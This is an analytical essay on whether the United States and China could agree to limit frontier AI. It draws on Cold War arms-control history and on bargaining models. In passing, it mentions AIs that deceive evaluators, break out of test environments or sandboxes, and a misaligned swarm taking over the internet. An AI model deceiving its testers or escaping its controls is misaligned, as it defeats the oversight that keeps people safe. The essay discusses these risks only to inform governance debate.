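Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Three days later Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind soon endorsed it.

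Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AIs might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought slowing AI by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

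In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He hoped this and other measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The *Global Times* editorial that called it a "Cold War playbook" accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI development before negotiating a slowdown, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). But the editorial still treated losing control of AI as a risk, and argued that excluding China would increase it, The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports.

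The best-known Chinese response came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He was probably complaining about fear of China, though Mint took him to be dismissing American warnings about AI's dangers. Reuters had asked him about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States, and other translations have him objecting to "threat narratives".

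The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Guo had responded to the proposal's framing and had taken no position on any way of pacing AI. Zhao added that version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework names self-improving models, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. The framework is only guidance, but its drafters clearly took these dangers seriously.

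### Why Beijing saw a tactic

According to four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, and the Chinese delegation called it almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

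This suspicion is reasonable if an insincere American would make the same proposal as a sincere one. Suppose a Chinese official sees a 50 per cent chance that Amodei is really afraid of AI. If he thinks a frightened executive and a cynical one would be equally likely to publish the essay, reading it should not change his estimate. He might think a frightened executive ten times as likely as a cynical one to stop training new models for six months and ask nothing of China. If Anthropic had done that, his estimate would have risen to 91 per cent. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is weaker evidence than such a pause would be, because evaluators don't stop the company from advancing.

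The experts whom the *Global Times* consulted thought that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was acting out of self-interest. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a roboticist who used to work with Amodei, said that companies gain political importance and higher valuations when they say AI will decide the future of civilisation. Some Americans agreed, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

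Amodei's requests are consistent if he sincerely fears both AI and the Chinese government, because a larger lead would let American labs slow down without falling behind. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) thinks Chinese analysts often miss such sincere beliefs because they look for explanations in balance sheets and polls. When she described Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, he found them almost too simple to believe.

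But even if Chinese leaders were sure that Amodei was sincere, they would have a good reason to refuse his plan, because it would leave China weaker and dependent on American promises. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that week that "you cannot do safety from second place". A Chinese official could use the same argument for overtaking the United States. Meanwhile, Beijing heard Trump call fear of AI a hoax and repeat that whoever wins AI wins.

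A person can accept AI's power and still decide to race. Liu Shengyu, a Chinese researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that AI might soon match or surpass him at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs models on chips. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would continue without him. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang found that comments from China's technology community overwhelmingly supported him. Liu doesn't speak for Beijing, but more evidence of AI's power would probably make someone with his views work harder.

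### Whether silence is safer

The main argument against staying silent about AGI, even if warnings can backfire, is that Beijing will learn about AI's power anyway. Chinese researchers can read American labs' publications, use their products and try to copy their methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. People who learn this much from American labs don't need a warning to see that AI is improving, so American silence would mainly deprive them of evidence about what goes wrong.

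This reply works less well for discoveries known only inside a lab. If an American company privately found that its AI could do most AI research, warning Beijing would reveal that the method works, much as Hiroshima showed Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb was possible. Silence might delay China's response by months. But Beijing could then find out late, from spies, when it could no longer catch up and had more reason to consider sabotage.

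Americans can also choose what to tell Beijing. They could share reports on how models deceived testers or escaped from sandboxes, which would reveal a lot about the problem of controlling AI, and leave out the methods that made the models capable. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

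## Missile defence and biological weapons: three disputes about a weapon's value

American officials tried to change a rival's mind about a weapon long before anyone proposed making Beijing afraid of AGI. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. Kosygin was unconvinced, but five years later their governments signed a treaty that allowed almost no such defences. Washington and Moscow also disagreed about the value of biological weapons in the 1970s and of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme in the 1980s, with very different results.

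### McNamara's lunch with Kosygin

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. McNamara thought an attacker could overwhelm one for less than it cost to build. Suppose it costs 3 to stop a warhead and 1 to add one. A country that spends 300 on defence can stop 100 warheads, but its rival can cancel the effect by spending 100 to add 100 more. Both countries have then spent money without becoming safer.

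A weak defence could also make a first strike more tempting. A defence that can stop 100 warheads is little use against an attack by 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 850 of them, only 150 remain for retaliation, and the defence can stop 100 of those. The other side then has reason to fear a surprise attack and to build more missiles.

McNamara made his case at a lunch during the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official summary of the talks, Kosygin said that offensive weapons caused much more tension than defences, and asked what mankind could gain from a ban on defences alone. He was also shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper,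 and called this a "commercial approach".

McNamara and President Johnson answered that they wanted to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still objected that the American proposals covered only defences. He added that talk of smaller military budgets was academic during the Vietnam War. A later study in the Reagan Library titles its section on these discussions "Talking Past One Another".

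In August the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that there had probably been a misunderstanding. According to a letter by Thompson now at the National Security Archive (1967), Dobrynin complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could answer. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and inferred that officials in Moscow had been debating the question at length. Dobrynin also thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two men talked privately. These remarks suggest that some on the Soviet side were sympathetic to McNamara's argument, though Dobrynin may just have been polite to a colleague.

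### Why Moscow signed the ABM Treaty

Moscow agreed to negotiate in 1968, and talks began in November 1969. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a later protocol cut the limit to one site. The two governments also signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers, so the final deal met Kosygin's demand to cover offensive weapons.

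Soviet officials came to accept much of McNamara's reasoning. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig finds that by 1983 the prevailing view in both countries was that defences could threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. But the Soviet government had not concluded that defences were useless. In 1978 it approved two new systems, one for the Moscow region and one for major administrative centres and military sites. Officials may also have adopted McNamara's reasoning only during the negotiations or after the treaty, in which case it can't explain why they began to negotiate.

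A change in the balance of forces could explain the timing. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a journalist's 1968 commentary republished in 2016, argued that Soviet leaders agreed to talks because they now felt as strong as the United States. In 1967 Thompson had needed to assure Dobrynin that Washington was not trying to "freeze an advantage". Soviet officials had less reason to fear this once they had nearly caught up. Beijing might likewise find limits on AI easier to accept if it were closer to the frontier.

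Cost probably mattered too. Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful projects. The United States was also learning to put several warheads on each missile, which made stopping an attack even more expensive.

Finally, Moscow wanted to stop an American system. Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back from full ABM development to give talks a chance, so the Soviet Union lost little by delaying. His successor, Richard Nixon, pressed ahead with the Safeguard system, which survived a tied Senate vote in August 1969. Serious negotiations began three months later. The timing supports the idea that Safeguard was a useful bargaining chip, but Moscow had agreed to talk before Nixon took office.

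Soviet near-equality and the American programme therefore explain the treaty's timing better than McNamara's lunchtime talk does. But his argument may help explain what the treaty covered, since governments that only wanted to save money could have cut other weapons and left defences alone.

Each side could also check the most important limits by satellite, because ABM systems need large radars and launch sites. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. Moscow denied the violation but admitted it in 1989. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

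### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work. Officials called the weapons unpredictable and thought they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over about three years.

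The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, committed its members to do the same. A British draft had included on-site inspections, but Washington and Moscow left them out of the text they agreed on. A government that thinks a weapon is nearly useless has less reason to insist on inspections, because it expects to lose little if a rival cheats.

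The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and by the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention it had decided to build a much larger programme using genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to keep and expand it.

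Smirnov had to overcome opposition from colleagues who thought the programme was ineffective and, as Soviet nuclear forces grew, unnecessary. Their view was close to Nixon's. Both governments had advocates and sceptics of biological weapons, but the sceptics prevailed in the United States and the advocates in the Soviet Union.

The Soviet advocates probably also imagined uses that Americans discounted. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that plague or smallpox could have killed people who survived a nuclear exchange, and many thought China was the likely target. Someone planning for such a war could see biological weapons as adding to nuclear ones rather than as a poor substitute for them. But none of these scientists had access to war plans, so their accounts are informed guesses.

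### Whether Moscow thought Nixon was lying

Many people in the Soviet programme heard that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. All the former scientists who spoke to Leitenberg and Zilinskas had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing them. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit was superficial.

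Soviet officers could also misread what Americans published. In 1970, a US Army journal ran an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. In a Soviet military journal, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true of American journals.

American intelligence made the misunderstanding worse. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons research, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Virtual Biosecurity Center). *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this operation "a horrendous mistake" because it implied that the United States had a secret biological programme. Garthoff (2000)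 had already asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether the deceivers were "a little too clever".

The United States was therefore telling the Soviet Union the truth in public, while its agents had suggested the opposite in secret. A Soviet intelligence officer could easily have trusted the secret version more because he thought the Americans didn't want him to have it. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

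But Zilinskas thinks the most senior Soviet intelligence chiefs must have known that the American programme had ended. They may not have told their subordinates. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons, and Smirnov probably used the story of a hidden American programme to persuade sceptical generals.

The decision to cheat doesn't show what the Politburo believed. A leader who thought the Americans were cheating would want a programme to match theirs, but one who knew they had stopped might want it even more, because the Soviet Union would then be the only superpower with these weapons. The relevant Soviet files are still closed, so historians can't tell which view prevailed at the top. Sincere suspicion was probably common lower down and helped the programme's advocates win, but Ovchinnikov's ambitions for Soviet biology and the army's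 desire for new technology would have given the programme strong support even without that suspicion.

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for a long time. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders were still debating the cover-up the following year, despite American and British protests. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed to foreign inspectors, and under Vladimir Putin the government returned to denying that the programme had existed.

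### Star Wars and its sceptics

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. He hoped to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. The speech started a loud argument among Americans about whether this could work, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel found that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could destroy missiles.

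Soviet leaders accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike, but their own scientists doubted the technology. The Soviet Union had ended a missile-defence laser project in 1978 because it didn't perform well enough. After Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000.

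The Soviet defence industry asked for a Star Wars programme of its own anyway. In July 1985 the leadership approved dozens of projects to have the technology for a many-layered defence ready by 1995. Podvig, who reconstructed these decisions from the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, finds that many of the projects already existed and that their managers had put them under the new label to get more reliable funding. A rival intelligence agency could have mistaken the package for proof that Moscow believed in SDI.

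### The deadlock at Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles if Reagan would keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, Gorbachev withdrew his concessions, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

A leader can reasonably refuse such a trade even if he accepts that the system will probably fail. Suppose he thinks a missile defence has a 10 per cent chance of working and would be worth 1,000 if it did, while the agreement on offer is worth 80. He values the defence at 100 on average, so he keeps it. An adviser who put the chance at 2 per cent would value it at 20 and take the deal. The leader would also expect to lose more from a ban on testing than the adviser would, because he thinks tests might show that he was right.

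Gorbachev's position looks stranger, since he gave up an agreement he wanted in order to limit a system his own experts doubted. Podvig gives two reasons. Soviet officials had long believed they couldn't safely reduce their missiles unless both sides limited defences. They were also struggling to control their defence industry, and a mutual limit would have restrained Soviet projects as well as American ones.

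Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defence. By July 1987 the military and industry had a detailed plan. New engines would burn out sooner, leaving American weapons less time to hit a rising missile. Missiles would spin so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long. Designers also studied a version of the large SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face several targets much earlier in the flight. Most of the measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap.

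Later that year Moscow effectively dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating the two countries' intermediate-range missiles. Podvig thinks the planned countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to do this. Supporters of SDI argue instead that the Soviet Union gave way because it could not afford to compete. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, accepts that no true Star Wars system emerged but has always felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

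The documents support Podvig's account better, because they show that arguments about moving military money to civilian uses became prominent only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Gorbachev may have worried about costs in conversations that the adviser's papers don't record. But if Moscow had lost hope of competing, it would be hard to explain why it kept developing missiles to beat the American defence. One of these projects, a gliding warhead, flew in tests in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as an answer to a newer American defence.

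Podvig (2013) calls SDI counterproductive as a bargaining chip. Safeguard may have worked better because Nixon was willing to give up most of it, whereas Reagan would not accept even a ten-year limit on testing.

### What three cases can show

| | Missile defence, 1967–72 | Biological weapons, 1969–92 | SDI, 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who doubted the weapon | McNamara | Nixon's government and some Soviet officers | Soviet experts and many American scientists |
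| Whether beliefs converged | Largely, though perhaps only after talks began | No | Only partly: Moscow became confident it could beat SDI, while Reagan kept his hopes |
| Whether each side could check compliance | Mostly, by satellite | No | Tests in space, but not laboratory work |
| Outcome | A treaty that lasted 30 years | A treaty that Moscow secretly broke | No limit on SDI, but a treaty on other missiles |

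The ABM Treaty was easier to check and mostly held, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and Moscow broke it on a huge scale. Insp
ection may explain the difference, but so may the threat of a response in kind. If Moscow had built a large missile defence, Washington could have revived its own. Washington had already given up its biological weapons before the convention, and its doubts about their value made it unlikely to rebuild them, so Moscow had less reason to fear such a response. Two cases can't separate these effects, so they don't show that inspection matters more than belief.

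The cases are better evidence against two common assumptions. Rivals can start negotiating about a weapon before they agree about its value, as Kosygin's government did when it agreed to talks a year after he rejected McNamara's argument. Expert doubt is also a poor guide to what a government will do. Reagan refused limits on a system that many scientists thought unworkable, and Soviet industry copied parts of it despite Velikhov's report. If most Chinese or American experts came to doubt that AGI was near, their governments might still refuse to limit work on it.

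If a government decides AGI isn't worth racing for, its rivals may not believe it. Nixon truthfully said the United States was giving up biological weapons, destroyed the stockpile and let a Soviet minister tour the laboratories, but many people in the Soviet programme were still told he was lying.

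## Whether disagreement about AGI makes restraint easier to agree

A government that thinks AGI is far off might not mind promising not to build it. If Beijing cares mainly about factories, robots and public services, a limit on training the most capable models would take away little that it wants, so it might agree in return for small concessions. If it later came to see AGI as decisive, it would demand far larger concessions or refuse. Anyone who fears AGI could therefore argue that Washington should seek a restraint agreement now, before Beijing changes its mind.

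Governments can negotiate before they agree about a technology's value, as Washington and Moscow did over missile defence. But the argument that disagreement makes restraint easier is based only on what the doubter would give up. The believer would have to stop building something it expects to be enormously valuable, in return for a promise from a rival that wasn't trying to build it.

### What a limit costs each side

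Suppose that under a limit on frontier AI, the doubter would lose 5, because the limit would slow some research it wants for other reasons, and gain 3, because its rival would slow down too. The doubter would then need at least 2 in compensation to agree. The believer would lose 80 by postponing AGI and gain 10 from the doubter's restraint, and it would lose 500 in a disaster.

After making the payment, the believer is 72 worse off, not counting any gain in safety. It signs only if the limit cuts the chance of disaster by more than 72/500, or 14.4 percentage points. A believer that puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent won't sign, even if the limit would remove the danger completely.

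If the rival were already racing, its restraint might be worth 50 to the believer, and a cut of 6.4 points would be enough at the same payment. A racing rival would ask for a larger payment, but the payment could rise to 42 before the deal became as unattractive as the one with the doubter. A racing rival also adds to the danger, so limiting both sides would probably remove more of it.

| Situation | Cut in the chance of disaster that the believer needs |
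|---|---|
| Believer limits itself alone | 80/500 = 16 points |
| Doubter signs for a payment of 2 | (80 − 10 + 2)/500 = 14.4 points |
| Doubter signs, but paying it costs the believer 20 | (80 − 10 + 20)/500 = 18 points |
| Believer sees a 60% chance that the doubter will otherwise start racing | (80 − 30 + 2)/500 = 10.4 points |
| Racing rival signs for a payment of 2 | (80 − 50 + 2)/500 = 6.4 points |
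| Racing rival signs for a payment of 42 | (80 − 50 + 42)/500 = 14.4 points |

A country that believes in AGI therefore has less reason to sign an agreement with a rival that doubts it. The believer could get most of the same safety by limiting itself, since the cut it needs falls only from 16 points to 14.4 if the doubter signs too.

The believer has a stronger case for acting early if it expects the doubter to change its mind. The gain of 10 could represent a 20 per cent chance that the doubter will start racing later, multiplied by the 50 that its restraint would then be worth. If the chance is 60 per cent, the gain is 30 and a cut of 10.4 points is enough.

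But the agreement would then have to survive the doubter changing its mind. The doubter might lose 5 from a limit when it signed but 60 once it thought AGI decisive, and a payment of 2 would no longer keep it in the agreement. It would also care more about the other side's restraint, which might now be worth 50 to it, so instead of leaving it might demand a payment of 10 to cover the difference.

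### Why chips are an awkward payment

Beijing would probably want chips in return, since its delegates have steered earlier AI talks towards export controls. A country that doubts AGI might value a shipment of chips at 2 because it would use them for hospital software and delivery robots. A country that believes in AGI might expect the same chips to bring its rival closer to it, and count giving them up as a loss of 20. In the example, the believer would then need a cut of 18 points, so it would do better to keep the chips and limit only itself.

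An offer to pay could also change what the doubter believes. A country offered money not to build something it considers nearly worthless may wonder what its rival knows, and may also suspect that the rival wants to preserve its lead. Beijing already tends towards the second explanation, since Sullivan says Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

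Some Americans also suspect that China is misleading them. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and obtains concessions that the United States later regrets, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization and talks on cybersecurity under President Obama. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims.

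But China wouldn't necessarily gain by pretending to doubt AGI. In the example, a doubter can ask for little for holding back, while a racing rival could ask for as much as 42. Paying countries to hold back rewards them for looking eager, so a government that expected such an offer would have reason to announce a large AGI programme first.

### A pause in each side's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about a moratorium on superintelligence. Their paper presents the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that *The New Indian Express* described. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the institute has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

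In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as a lead of 0.15 would give it, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W is close to a decisiveness belief. A catastrophe costs both sides C, which can be greater than 1. If the leader pauses, the laggard pauses too when C is at least

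W × P × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1.

P is the leader's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Greater uncertainty makes the outcome depend more on luck.

With a lead of 0.2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time if both pause and 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. When C is below about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause.

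If the two states are level and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Both would prefer a mutual pause, so diplomacy could bring one about by convincing each that the other intends to pause.

Roussel and his co-authors give both states the same W, but the laggard's threshold depends only on its own W. If the laggard doubts that AGI is decisive and has a W of 0.2, the formula gives a threshold slightly below zero, so it would pause if the leader paused, even with no fear of catastrophe. This supports the hopeful argument, because a doubter wouldn't exploit the leader's caution.

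The model is less convincing about the leader, because it doesn't count delay as a loss. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the leader keeps its 88 per cent chance of being that state. In the earlier example, delay is the main reason the believer loses 80. A leader that expected AGI to cure diseases and double its economy would almost certainly see a ten-year moratorium as a loss.

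Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise the value of C they act on. They point to open letters, American polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. These are evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public, but they offer little evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Roussel and colleagues also cite Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked when he returned to office. Their model assumes that both sides know the cost of a catastrophe, and they leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

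### Paying with knowledge

Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*. The leader keeps working towards what they call transformative AI, while the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to competing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to come first, and fewer people are testing dangerous new systems.

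A leader's promise to share knowledge with a laggard is more credible than a promise to pay it cash. If the leader pays cash while moving further ahead, the laggard eventually becomes too weak to resume the race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't sign. If the leader keeps sharing knowledge instead, the laggard keeps its ability to race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

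This makes it harder for Washington and Beijing to choose what China should get in return for restraint. A believer in AGI would rather offer China lower tariffs than chips, but Washington could raise tariffs again once China had fallen far behind. Chips would keep China able to compete, so Beijing could trust that offer, but a believer would hate to make it for the same reason.

The size of the gap also matters. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it sees too little threat to justify what it would give up. When they lower the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer accept it.

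This model gives both sides the same stakes, so it doesn't cover a race in which the leader believes in AGI and the other side doubts it. The doubter should accept restraint more readily, but the believer would still fear losing. If the doubter was doing frontier research anyway for its ordinary benefits, the believer would have reason to compensate it for restraint, since that research might lead to AGI without the doubter aiming for it. Many people think China is pursuing AI in roughly this way.

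Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. The two superpowers first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final treaty also promised those countries civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances explain part of this. Some scholars deny that the treaty was meant to trade civilian technology for restraint, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb.

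The pact would restrain only the country that is behind, so it wouldn't protect China if China came to fear American AGI. The United States would also have to offer Chinese labs something they couldn't get without the pact, and they already learn a lot from American publications and products. Washington is instead trying to stop those labs from distilling American models.

### Checking a limit

Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that a moratorium could be in both states' interest and still fail because neither could verify it. Satellites could find the large radars that missile defence needed. They can also find a large data centre, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors in China would also miss the training that Chinese labs do on Nvidia chips abroad.

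Governments could check some limits by counting chips or requiring operators to report training runs above a certain size. A ban on models above a certain level of ability would be much harder to check, because a developer can keep a model secret and use better methods to reach the same level with fewer chips.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes work even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may decide that cheating isn't worth the expense and the risk of an accident, especially if AGI is probably many discoveries away. They also think large-scale cheating would be visible in hiring and purchases. These findings are encouraging mainly for governments that expect AGI to take a long time, since anyone who expects a small team to set off recursive self-improvement next year would still find small-scale cheating frightening.

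Cheating matters less at first if the rival is a doubter. Suppose the believer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will secretly ignore the limit, so the rival's restraint is worth only 60 per cent as much. The cut in danger that the believer needs then rises from 6.4 points to 10.4 if the rival is racing, but only from 14.4 to 15.2 if it is a doubter. But the agreement is supposed to last after the doubter changes its mind, so the believer would want strict inspections from the start. A doubter that gains only 3 from the limit might reasonably refuse to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

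American mistrust of China's stated doubts about AGI makes this worse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans in AI can't believe China isn't focused on AGI, and wonder whether it has "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Beijing would have trouble proving that no such programme exists.

### What Chinese officials have offered

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that Beijing would cooperate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper's best evidence is Xi's statement in a July speech in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This is much clearer than the official phrase "safe and controllable". In 2023 China's ambassador to the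 UN, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries.

These statements show that loss of control is an acceptable subject for Chinese leaders, but none is an offer to limit frontier AI. The officials mostly call for global rules, warning systems and a larger role for the UN, where China has many friends. The starkest warnings in MIRI's collection, including those about human extinction, come from scientists such as Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao.

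A country that is behind also has reason to call for restraint, whatever it believes about AI, because a common limit would hold back the leader most. Xi's words would be stronger evidence of what he believes if he had named a limit that would bind Chinese labs, or had agreed to let foreigners check compliance.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A Chinese scholar says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) that this made AI a standing item in talks between the governments, but they held no second session for at least the next two years.

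The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had done with climate talks. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss safety and security risks.

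Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" and so dismissed American fears of runaway AI, which they thought had little to do with how they were using AI. If he is right, doubt about AGI made restraint harder to discuss. A country that doubts AGI may give up little by accepting a limit, but it also sees little reason to negotiate one. The newspaper adds that if only Americans are trying to build AGI, it is hard to explain why China should share responsibility for stopping it.

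In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. According to CCTV, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement is a small but real example of restraint. It covers one use of AI, not how capable AI may become, and it doesn't provide for inspections. A government that believes in AGI and one that doubts it could both accept the statement, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up anything it was planning to do.

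### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. That changed after the shock of Claude Mythos in April. When Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments are concerned about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, a concern they can share without agreeing about AGI.

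Before the September summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the two countries were starting to agree about the importance of AI safety. She cited heads of American and Chinese labs, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who had been speaking more openly about preparing for AGI. On her account, talks became more promising as Chinese beliefs moved closer to American ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement made restraint easier. But the governments were also trying to calm a trade dispute, so shared concern about AI may not have been the main reason they met.

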